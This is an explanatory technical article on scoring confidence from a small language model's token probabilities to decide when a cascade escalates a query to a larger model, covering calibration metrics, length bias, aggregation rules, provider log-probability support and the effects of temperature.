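# Using a language model's token probabilities to decide when to call a stronger model

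## Token probabilities, calibration and model cascades

A language model cascade combines two or more language models so that a cheap one answers every query first and a more expensive one answers only some of them. With two models, the cheap *small model* writes an answer, and the system computes a *confidence score*, which should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. If the score is too low, the system drops the answer and sends the query to the stronger *large model*, a step called *escalation*. A cascade saves money because many queries are easy, but it depends heavily on the confidence score.

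A developer can get a confidence score by asking the model how sure it is, sampling several answers and counting how many agree, or training a separate grader. Token probabilities take the least extra computation, because the small model already computes them to write its answer. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) uses only scores that come from the same call as the answer, because sampling or questioning the model again would add to the computation that a cascade is meant to reduce.

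### Next-token probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far (the *prefix*), it computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. This gives positive probabilities that add up to 1, called the *next-token distribution*. The software then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or a random one in proportion to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. An answer of K tokens therefore takes K runs in sequence, which is why *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) describes generation with large models as slow.

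Suppose the prefix asks for the capital of Australia, and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next:

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| Perth | 0.05 | −3.00 |

If the model writes "Canberra" after giving it a probability of 0.60, that figure is the *token probability* and its natural logarithm, −0.51, is the *log-probability*. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given everything before it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. If the model then gives a full stop a probability of 0.90, the two-token answer has probability 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 and log-probability −0.51 − 0.11 = −0.62. Adding tokens cannot raise the product and usually lowers it, which is one cause of *length bias*,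 the tendency of a score to change with an answer's length regardless of its quality.

*Entropy* measures how spread out the whole distribution is. It is calculated as $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which gives 1.03 here. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.39 if all four had 0.25. The *margin* is the probability of the most likely token minus that of the runner-up, here 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The two measures can disagree because entropy depends on the probability of every token, while the margin depends only on the top two. For example, a distribution with two tokens at 0.50 each has an entropy of only 0.69, which indicates more certainty than 1.03, but its margin is 0, the lowest possible. Neither measure depends on which token the software picks. If sampling produces "Sydney", the token probability drops to 0.25, but the entropy and margin don't change.

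These numbers describe which token is likely to follow the prefix, and none of them is directly a probability that the answer is true. A model that could equally well begin with "The capital is" will give "Canberra" a lower probability as its first token, even if both openings lead to the same answer. Scoring only the option labels avoids this problem in multiple-choice tests. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, apply the softmax to the logits of the valid labels alone and use the margin between the top two probabilities as their score. This changes the scale, so a threshold tuned on the margin over all tokens will not suit the margin over labels alone, or the reverse. For example, if labels A to D get 0.30, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, and other tokens take the remaining half, renormalising raises A to 0.60 and doubles the margin from 0.15 to 0.30.

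### What a cascade costs

Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, give the standard set-up. The system escalates a query when its confidence score falls below a *threshold*. The share of queries above which this happens would be the accepted share; the share below it is the *escalation rate* $\rho$, and the average cost per query is

$$\text{cost} = c_{\text{small}} + \rho \cdot c_{\text{large}}.$$

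Every query runs through the small model, so its cost is not multiplied by $\rho$, the fraction of queries escalated. If the small model costs 1 unit per query and the large one costs 20, escalating 30% of queries costs an average of 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7 units per query, compared with 20 for using only the large model. The cascade is cheaper as long as $\rho$ is below $1 - c_{\text{small}}/c_{\text{large}}$, which is 95% here. If the small model costs half as much as the large one, the limit falls to 50%.

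The formula treats the large model's cost as a constant, but the cost varies by query. If the large model gives longer answers to hard queries, $c_{\text{large}}$ must be its average cost on the *escalated* queries, because a budget based on its average over all traffic would be too low.

The cascade's accuracy depends on how often the small model is right on the queries it keeps and how often the large model is right on the queries escalated to it. Escalating a query improves accuracy only if the small model was wrong and the large model is right. It reduces accuracy if the small model was right and the large model is wrong, and otherwise doesn't change it.

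Operators can control spending by fixing the threshold and letting the escalation rate vary with the traffic, or by fixing the rate. Hossen and colleagues fix the rate, ranking a whole set of queries by margin and escalating the lowest 25% or 50%. A live service receives queries one at a time, so it has to approximate this with a threshold chosen on earlier data.

### Routers and speculative decoding

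Unlike a cascade, a *router* chooses between the small and large model before either has answered. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) gives the example of RouteLLM, which uses human preference data to estimate how likely the strong model is to beat the weak one on a given query. A router generates only one answer per query, while a cascade uses both models whenever it escalates. However, the router must decide without the small model's answer and token probabilities, which are available to a cascade.

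Some cascades don't use token probabilities. FrugalGPT, another system in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, uses a small trained model to score an answer's reliability from the text of the query and the answer.

*Speculative decoding* is less like a cascade than it looks. The small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in parallel. *Faster Cascades via Speculative Decoding* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p/q)$, where $q$ is the small model's probability for the token and $p$ is the large model's. At the first rejection, the procedure discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement for the rejected token from the positive part of $p - q$, rescaled to sum to 1.

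The Australian example shows why this works. Suppose the large model gives Canberra a probability of 0.93, Sydney 0.05, and Melbourne and Perth 0.01 each. A drafted "Canberra" is always kept, while a drafted "Sydney" is kept with probability 0.05/0.25 = 0.20. The replacement for a rejected token is always "Canberra", because it is the only token with a higher probability under the large model than under the small one. "Canberra" is drafted 60% of the time and replaces a rejected token 33% of the time, so its final probability is 0.60 + 0.33 = 0.93, the same as under the large model.

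Speculative decoding thus saves time while keeping the large model's output distribution, and the large model takes part in every answer. A cascade doesn't guarantee the same distribution, so it can return an answer that the large model would never have given. This is usually a risk, but it sometimes helps, and Narasimhan and colleagues note that cascades can outperform the large model on its own.

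### Chow's rule

The usual escalation rule is Chow's rule, which for a single prediction is to call the stronger model when the probability of the predicted class is below a threshold. It is named after Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) dealt with pattern-recognition systems that may decline to classify an input.

Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong answer and $d$ for a refusal. An answer that is right with probability $p$ has an expected penalty of $1 - p$, so refusing is better whenever $p < 1 - d$. If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, $d$ is 0.1 and the system should refuse when $p$ is below 0.90.

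Applying this to a cascade requires two assumptions. The first is that the small model's confidence is enough to decide when to call the large model, even though the large model can be wrong too. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the best rule compares both models' chances of being right, and that the small model's confidence is enough when, for instance, the large model's error rate is the same on every query. The second assumption is that $p$ is the true probability of being right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

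### Calibration and ranking

A score is *calibrated* if it agrees with actual accuracy. In the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made standard, 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. (*Entropy calibration*, which compares a model's entropy on its own text with its loss on human text, is a separate property.) *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures the shortfall. It sorts answers into bins by score, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

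$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC to ECE for signals that may rank answers sensibly even though their values mean little as probabilities.

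Here are ten invented answers, six right and four wrong, with three different scores. ECE uses ten bins of equal width.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 4 | yes | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 5 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| 6 | yes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 7 | no | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
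| 8 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 9 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| **ECE** | | 0 | 0 | 0.345 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. Score C ranks every right answer above every wrong one, but it averages 0.945 when only 60% of the answers are right. Score B is calibrated and ranks the answers moderately well.

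If the operator can escalate a fixed number of answers, say four, using score C sends the four wrong answers to the large model. Score B has five answers tied at 0.40, three of them wrong, so escalating a random four of those five catches 2.4 errors on average. Using score A amounts to choosing at random, which catches 1.6 on average. When the number of escalations is fixed, only the ranking matters, so C's inflated values do no harm.

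Suppose instead that the operator has no labelled answers and sets the threshold at 0.80, wanting at least 80% of the returned small-model answers to be right. With score B, the system returns five small-model answers, four of them right, which meets the target. With score A, it escalates everything, which is safe but expensive. With score C, it escalates nothing, and four wrong answers out of ten go to users as *accepted errors*. An operator can rely on the threshold to limit the expected error rate only if the score is calibrated. The expected error rate among accepted answers is then the average of 1 minus their scores, which is at most 1 minus the threshold.

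C's fault is easier to repair than A's. With enough labelled answers, a developer can map C's scores onto accurate probabilities without changing their order. Remapping can't help A, because A gives right and wrong answers the same score.

Two studies of confidence that models state in words also show that a lower ECE does not always mean a score is better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, using Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement (0.037 against 0.070) but only half the *resolution*, a measure of how far accuracy differs between high-scoring and low-scoring groups. It looked calibrated because it stayed close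 to the overall accuracy of 28%, much as score A does. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibrated confidence. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, so a developer who tracked only ECE would have missed that the model's confidence was no better at identifying its mistakes.

ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Ghosh and colleagues tested a third score, from a classifier that takes the model's internal states as input. On the same data, its ECE was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten. Comparing ECE values from two papers means little unless both used the same binning.

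AUROC averages over the whole ranking, but a cascade that escalates 10% of its queries depends mostly on the order near the bottom. AUROC also gives equal weight to errors that the large model would fix and errors that it would repeat. Bouchard proves that the average gain over random escalation depends on how well the score predicts both models' correctness.

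## Turning many token probabilities into one confidence score

A 50-token answer has 50 token probabilities, 50 margins and 50 entropies, but a threshold applies to a single number. To get that number, a developer has to decide which tokens to count, which quantity to take from each, and how to combine the values. Each decision can change which answers the cascade escalates.

### Which tokens to count

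Counting every token in the output is easiest, and it works well when the output contains only the answer, but often it contains other text too. Suppose a small model sorts customer emails and writes `{"category": "refund", "urgent": false}`. The braces, quotation marks and field names follow a fixed format, so their probabilities are close to 1 whether or not the email is about a refund. Only "refund" and "false" express the model's decisions. If those two tokens have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.99, and twelve formatting tokens have 0.999 each, the geometric mean is 0.96 over the whole output but 0.77 over the two deciding tokens. Gupta and colleagues make the same point about factual questions, where a model can rightly give high probabilities to articles and grammar but a low one to the name that answers the question.

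In multiple-choice tasks, the developer can score either an option's label or its full text, but the two scores are not interchangeable. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) fine-tuned very small language models to write the correct label, then used the same models to rank the options' full texts by log-probability. The models had mainly learned to produce the label, and they were consistently less accurate at ranking the texts.

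Choosing which tokens to count is harder when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the final answer "42" mostly repeats it, and its probability can be close to 1 even when the reasoning is wrong. Counting the reasoning tokens too avoids this problem, but it can add thousands of tokens, many of them ordinary wording that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

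Instead of keeping some tokens and dropping the rest, a developer can give each token a weight. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses one such score, Meaning-Aware Response Scoring (MARS), which raises each token probability $p_t$ to a power $w_t$ and multiplies the results. In logarithms, that is

$$\text{weighted score} = \sum_{t=1}^{K} w_t \log p_t,$$

where $K$ is the number of tokens and $w_t$ is larger for tokens that help to answer the question. Setting every weight to 1 gives the log-probability of the whole answer, and setting the weights to 0 outside the deciding fields gives a score for those fields alone. TokenSAR, which *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) describes as an alternative to plain averaging, also uses a weighted average. The drawback is that the system needs an extra step to work out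 the weights for every answer.

### Which quantity to take from each token

The log-probability of the token the model wrote is the usual choice, and services that return any probabilities normally include it. Calculating the margin or the entropy also requires probabilities for other tokens, which some services don't return.

If the software samples from the model's unmodified distribution, the expected log-probability of the next token is exactly minus the entropy. In the Australian example, the probability-weighted average of the four log-probabilities is −1.03, and the entropy is 1.03. Because entropy averages over all the possible tokens, it doesn't depend on which one the software happens to pick. That helps when measuring how unsure the model was at that point, but it also means the entropy doesn't reflect that the software picked "Sydney".

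*Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (Flores, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) compared how strongly average token probability and average token entropy correlated with output quality. It tested two small models, BART Base and Flan-T5 Base, on nine translation, question-answering and summarisation datasets. Average probability had the stronger correlation in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for Flan-T5 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, where the correlation was 0.58 for probability and 0.05 for entropy. Both models are old and needed fine-tuning for each task, so the result is a reason to try probability first on a new model, but not to rule out entropy.

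Both quantities can make a good answer look doubtful when the model divides its probability among several good answers, such as five good translations of one sentence. A cascade would then send that sentence to the stronger model for no benefit. Flores and colleagues propose generating 100 candidate outputs and measuring the shape of the distribution over them, for example by summing the squares of the candidates' rescaled probabilities. This score had a median rank of 2 among the nine they tested, against 4 for average token probability. But generating 100 candidates could easily use up the money that a cascade is meant to save.

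### How to combine the tokens

Let $p_t$ be the probability of the $t$-th token that the model wrote. The examples below apply the four most common ways of combining these probabilities to two invented answers. Answer A has 5 tokens, each with probability 0.9. Answer B has 50 tokens, 49 with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.3.

| Score | Formula | Answer A | Answer B | Ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
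| Sum | $\sum_t \log p_t$ | −0.53 | −1.70 | A |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_t \log p_t$ | −0.105 | −0.034 | B |
| Minimum | $\min_t \log p_t$ | −0.105 | −1.20 | A |
| Median | $Q_{0.5}(\log p_1, \dots, \log p_K)$ | −0.105 | −0.010 | B |

The sum of the token log-probabilities is the log-probability of the whole answer, which has probability 0.59 for A and 0.18 for B. The exponential of their mean is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, 0.90 for A and 0.97 for B. The reciprocal of the geometric mean is the *perplexity*. The *quantile* $Q_\alpha$ is the value that a share $\alpha$ of the tokens fall below, so $Q_0$ is the minimum, $Q_{0.5}$ is the median, and 80% of the tokens fall below $Q_{0.8}$.

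Margins and entropies usually enter as averages. With $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ for the two highest probabilities at step $t$, and $H_t$ for the entropy at that step,

$$\text{mean margin} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\bigl(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\bigr), \qquad \text{mean entropy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} H_t.$$

High entropy means low confidence, so the system has to reverse its sign before comparing it with a threshold.

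Whether A or B should get the higher score depends on what B's low-probability token is. If it is the date in an answer about when a treaty was signed, the minimum is the better measure, because averaging the date with 49 easy tokens hides its low probability. If it is a choice between "The" and "This" at the start of a sentence, it doesn't affect correctness, so the mean is better because it gives that token little weight. A formula that uses only the probabilities can't distinguish these cases.

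### Length bias

Summing log probabilities penalises longer answers. If every token has probability 0.99, a 10-token answer has probability 0.90 and a 100-token answer has 0.37. A cascade that escalates everything below 0.5 would escalate the longer answer, although its tokens are just as probable as those in the shorter one.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes that penalty but can introduce the opposite bias, in favor of longer answers. Suppose the model restates the question before giving answer A, which adds 20 tokens with probability 0.99 each and leaves the content unchanged. The sum of the log probabilities falls from −0.53 to −0.73, while the geometric mean of the probabilities rises from 0.90 to 0.97.

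A compromise is to divide the sum by $K^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ gives the sum and $\alpha = 1$ gives the mean. Answer A ranks above B for values of $\alpha$ up to about 0.51 and below it for larger ones. A developer who picks $\alpha$ by convention may therefore decide the ranking without noticing. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* credits Malinin and Gales (2020) with popularising division by length and calls it an ad hoc solution.

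### The experiments of Gupta and colleagues

Gupta and colleagues showed how these biases affect a cascade. They used FLAN-T5, a family of instruction-tuned models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, and mostly paired the Base model with the Large one. Each prompt included a few worked examples, and the models generated answers by greedy decoding. The main results cover 17 datasets, from yes-or-no questions with one-token answers to translations averaging about 54 tokens.

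For each score, the researchers varied the threshold to take the escalation rate from 0 to 100%, and plotted the cascade's quality against that rate. The area under this curve is the cascade's average quality over all escalation rates. Quality means accuracy on most tasks. For translation, it means BLEURT, a learned measure of how well an output matches a reference translation. The areas can't be compared between tasks, so the table also gives the change relative to escalating queries at random.

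| Dataset | Average reference length (tokens) | Sum | Mean | Minimum | 0.8 quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence relations) | 1.9 | 0.627 (−2.6%) | 0.642 (−0.3%) | 0.631 (−2.0%) | 0.691 (+7.3%) | 0.711 (+10.4%) |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.0 | 0.073 (−13.1%) | 0.087 (+3.6%) | 0.073 (−13.1%) | 0.086 (+2.4%) | 0.097 (+15.5%) |
| TyDiQA (Swahili questions) | 12.2 | 0.170 (+9.7%) | 0.147 (−5.2%) | 0.166 (+7.1%) | 0.140 (−9.7%) | 0.163 (+5.2%) |
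| WMT German to French | 33.6 | 0.390 (0.0%) | 0.392 (+0.5%) | 0.391 (+0.3%) | 0.401 (+2.8%) | 0.404 (+3.6%) |
| WMT French to English | 35.3 | 0.618 (+2.8%) | 0.595 (−1.0%) | 0.618 (+2.8%) | 0.614 (+2.2%) | 0.619 (+3.0%) |

The sum and the mean each did worse than random escalation on some datasets. On French-to-English translation, the sum escalated the longest outputs first, while the mean overcorrected for length and escalated short ones. Average token probability rose with position in the output, so short translations consisted mostly of lower-probability early tokens, while long ones also had many higher-probability later tokens to raise their mean.

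Some preference for escalating long outputs was justified, so a score unrelated to length would have lost useful information. The longest translations often contained loops, such as "a little a little a little", and BLEURT scores fell as length increased. An ideal rule, which ranked translations for escalation by how much better the large model's version was, also favoured long outputs, but less strongly than the sum did.

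No single quantile was best on every task. On French-to-English translation, the minimum flagged outputs with repetitions and unknown characters, because those tokens had low probabilities, while the 0.8 quantile flagged short, uncertain outputs. Both beat random escalation on this task, but the 0.4 quantile did not. The 0.8 quantile was the best of the simple scores on MNLI and among the worst on the Swahili questions.

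Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to combine the scores and predict whether calling the large model would help. Its inputs are the sum, the mean and 20 quantiles. The number of quantiles stays the same however long the answer is, and they worked better than the raw token probabilities padded with zeros. They trained the network on at most 10,000 examples per dataset. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the target was 1 if the large model was right and the small model was wrong, and 0 otherwise. For translation, the target was the difference between the two models' BLEURT scores.

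The learned rule beat or matched every simple score on 10 of the 17 datasets. It did worse than the plain sum on all three TyDiQA languages, where it had only about 3,600 training examples per language. On the Indonesian questions, the sum gained 7.4% over random escalation and the learned rule only 2.2%, although the paper calls the difference minimal wherever another method is better. A simple score may be safer when there is little labelled data.

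The researchers also calculated an AUROC for predicting whether the large model would do better than the small one:

| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Best quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| WMT German to French | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The 0.31 on TriviaQA is well below chance, so escalating the answers with the *highest* sums would have worked better. This is probably because both models missed most of these questions, so the small model's least probable answers were often to questions the large model couldn't answer either.

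One version of the rule also used the small model's averaged internal representation of its answer and an early-layer representation from the large model. This raised the AUROC to 0.95 on MNLI and 0.71 on TriviaQA, but translation stayed at 0.62. This version requires running part of the large model on every query, which the simple cost formula leaves out.

### Later tests of length correction

Later work on other models confirms that dividing by length is an unreliable correction. *Punching Above Their Weight* compared averaging the log-probability with dividing it by the number of characters. Dividing by characters often ranked the options better on two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and PIQA, but averaging worked better for some of the paper's fine-tuned models.

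Token counts also depend on the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether models gave grammatical sentences a higher log-probability than ungrammatical ones. "Himself" took two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns took one, which distorted comparisons of summed log-probabilities. In another test, a model passed under the length-normalised score only because the grammatical sentence was longer.

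*LBR* (2026) offers an explanation for the mean's bias, based on systems that recommend products by generating their titles. After such a system writes "The Lord of the", few titles in the catalogue remain possible, so the next tokens have probabilities near 1. Long titles contain more of these easy tokens, and the mean gives them the same weight as more informative ones. An earlier method, D3, tried to fix the bias by not dividing by the number of tokens, but *LBR* found that this did not work.

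Correcting for length seems to help with long answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) tested UMPIRE, an uncertainty score that combines several sampled responses. Length normalisation made only small, inconsistent differences on short answers about images, but the normalised version beat every other method on long-form generation. The paper recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers.

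These four studies ranked candidate texts or sampled responses and did not run cascades, though Bouchard has since compared nine scores for escalation. The four studies support the finding about length but don't show whether the learned rule would give similar gains with current models.

### Which providers return log-probabilities

A cascade needs log-probabilities only from the small model, so it doesn't matter if the large model's provider withholds them. A developer who runs an open-weight small model has every logit and can calculate any of these scores. Hosted models give more limited access to token probabilities, and that access has changed several times.

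OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability parameters from a request unless reasoning effort is set to `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that setting, so they cannot supply a score, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. When reasoning is on, log-probabilities are unavailable for both the hidden reasoning and the visible answer. A cascade built on one of those three models therefore has to run it with reasoning off, and the relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy in that mode.

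Reports from users of the previous generation of models suggest testing the exact request before building on it. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user got the chosen token's log-probability from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but requests for two or more alternatives per token failed. This would have broken a cascade that used the margin, though one that used the mean could have kept running. In a later post, GPT-5.4 accepted a request for 20 alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The user who posted *GPT-5.1/5.2* received an empty list of log-probabilities after switching on Structured Outputs, a feature that forces the response to follow a JSON format, which is a problem for anyone who wants to score only the deciding fields.

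Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform with the guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, but has since withdrawn them from newer models. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* described how to request 1 to 20 candidates per token, but the current version does not. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while 2.5 Flash still did. A reply said that this was intended for all 3.X models. Some users seem to have had no warning. One wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that working code had begun to return errors that day, and another reported losing access on 2.5 as well. Since the reply concerns only the 3.X series, it would be worth testing Gemini 4 before using it.

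Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* covers a layer that lets developers call Claude with code written for OpenAI's models. It lists both log-probability parameters as ignored, and the layer drops most unsupported fields without an error. A program could therefore end up summing an empty list of log-probabilities. That sum is 0, which is also the log-probability of an event with probability 1, so the program would give every answer perfect confidence and never call the stronger model. It should treat missing values as an error.

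Even when a service returns the 20 most likely tokens at each position, the entropy computed from them is only approximate. Suppose those 20 tokens have a combined probability of 0.98 and the vocabulary has 200,000 tokens. The missing 0.02 adds between about 0.08 nats, if it all belongs to one token, and about 0.32 nats, if it is spread evenly over the rest. The margin is exact because it needs only the top two tokens.

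### Temperature and truncated sampling

*Temperature* is a setting that makes token choice more or less random. The software divides every logit by the temperature $T$ before the softmax, which changes the probabilities to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 favours the likely tokens, and one above 1 evens out the distribution. *Truncated sampling* removes unlikely tokens before the draw. In one version, top-P, the software keeps tokens, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. In Google Cloud's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so with top-P at 0.5 the model can pick only A or B.

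In the Australian example, these settings have the following effects:

| Next token | Original | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 2$ | Top-P of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Perth | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |

If a service reports probabilities calculated before sampling settings such as temperature and top-P are applied, the settings affect which tokens appear in the answer but not the probability of a given token after a given prefix. If it reports probabilities calculated afterward, a threshold tuned at one temperature is wrong at another. Changing the temperature can also change which of two tokens scores higher. At a temperature of 1, a token with probability 0.6 and one alternative at 0.4 scores higher than a token with probability 0.5 and ten alternatives at 0.05 each. At a temperature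 of 0.5, the first token's probability becomes 0.69 and the second's becomes 0.91. In the extreme case, a top-P of 0.5 leaves only "Canberra", with a reported probability of 1, and a score built from such probabilities would not show how unsure the model was.

Sampling can also make the margin misleading because, as the earlier version of Google Cloud's page warned, the chosen token might not be the top candidate. The margin then measures the lead of a token that wasn't chosen. Greedy decoding, which Gupta and colleagues used, avoids this problem.

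A developer can test whether a service reports probabilities before or after applying the temperature. The test is to send the same prompt at two temperatures and compare the probabilities reported for the first token's alternatives. Because the prefix is identical, the model's original distribution should be almost the same in both requests. If the reported values differ by much more than they do between repeated requests at one temperature, the service is applying the temperature first, and the developer should settle on sampling settings before choosing a threshold.

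## How well token confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

### Calibration before and after post-training

Developers train a language model in two stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict the next token in a very large body of text and produces a *base model*. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. Early studies found that base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that post-training made their calibration worse. These studies used the probability of an option's label as the model's confidence in that answer.

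Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a model trained with RLHF looked badly miscalibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on several tasks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report for the finding that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. On practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave a probability of about 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at the same probability.

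*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for open-ended questions, though it measures confidence by agreement between samples rather than by token probability. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and used the share that gave the most common answer as the confidence. Nearly all the base models they tested, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version with further training by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

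They attribute the difference to the training objective. Pretraining penalises a model more when it gives a lower log-probability to the text that actually follows. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove such errors when they are easy to correct. Fine-tuning on example answers uses the same penalty, but DPO and reinforcement learning do not.

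*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar effect in the token probabilities themselves. In models built on Mistral and Llama, the distribution over the first token became sharper at each stage of post-training. Preference training and reinforcement learning multiplied the number of confident errors by up to 13.7.

Scores that are too high can still rank answers well, as score C did in the ten-answer example. Calibration studies therefore can't show whether a post-trained small model is good enough for a cascade, and the developer also has to test how well its scores rank answers.

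### Testing a score before building on it

The test needs a sample of real queries with known answers. The developer runs both models on all of them, grades the results, computes a confidence score for each small-model answer and calculates the AUROC. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) shows several ways in which such a test can mislead. The researchers discovered most of them after being misled in their own work.

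They compared average token log-probability with *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers from the small model, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the entropy of the groups' shares, which is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing. They tested 250 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with Gemma 3 models of 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. They also ran 96 synthetic arithmetic problems twice with a pair of Gemma models. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether the small model is wrong, and for predicting whether escalation fixes the answer because the small model is wrong and the large one is right.

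| Score | GSM8K: small model wrong | GSM8K: escalation fixes it | Synthetic: small model wrong | Synthetic: escalation fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.647 | 0.648 | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.41, 0.38 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.871 | 0.734 | 0.83, 0.87 | 0.61, 0.67 |
| Difficulty of the question | 0.649 | 0.522 | 0.84, 0.83 | 0.56, 0.56 |

Semantic entropy is much better at predicting whether the small model is wrong than whether the large model would correct it. Some questions are too hard for both models, and the small model is as unsure about those as about the ones the large model would get right. A developer who reports only how well semantic entropy predicts the small model's mistakes will overestimate what escalation can achieve.

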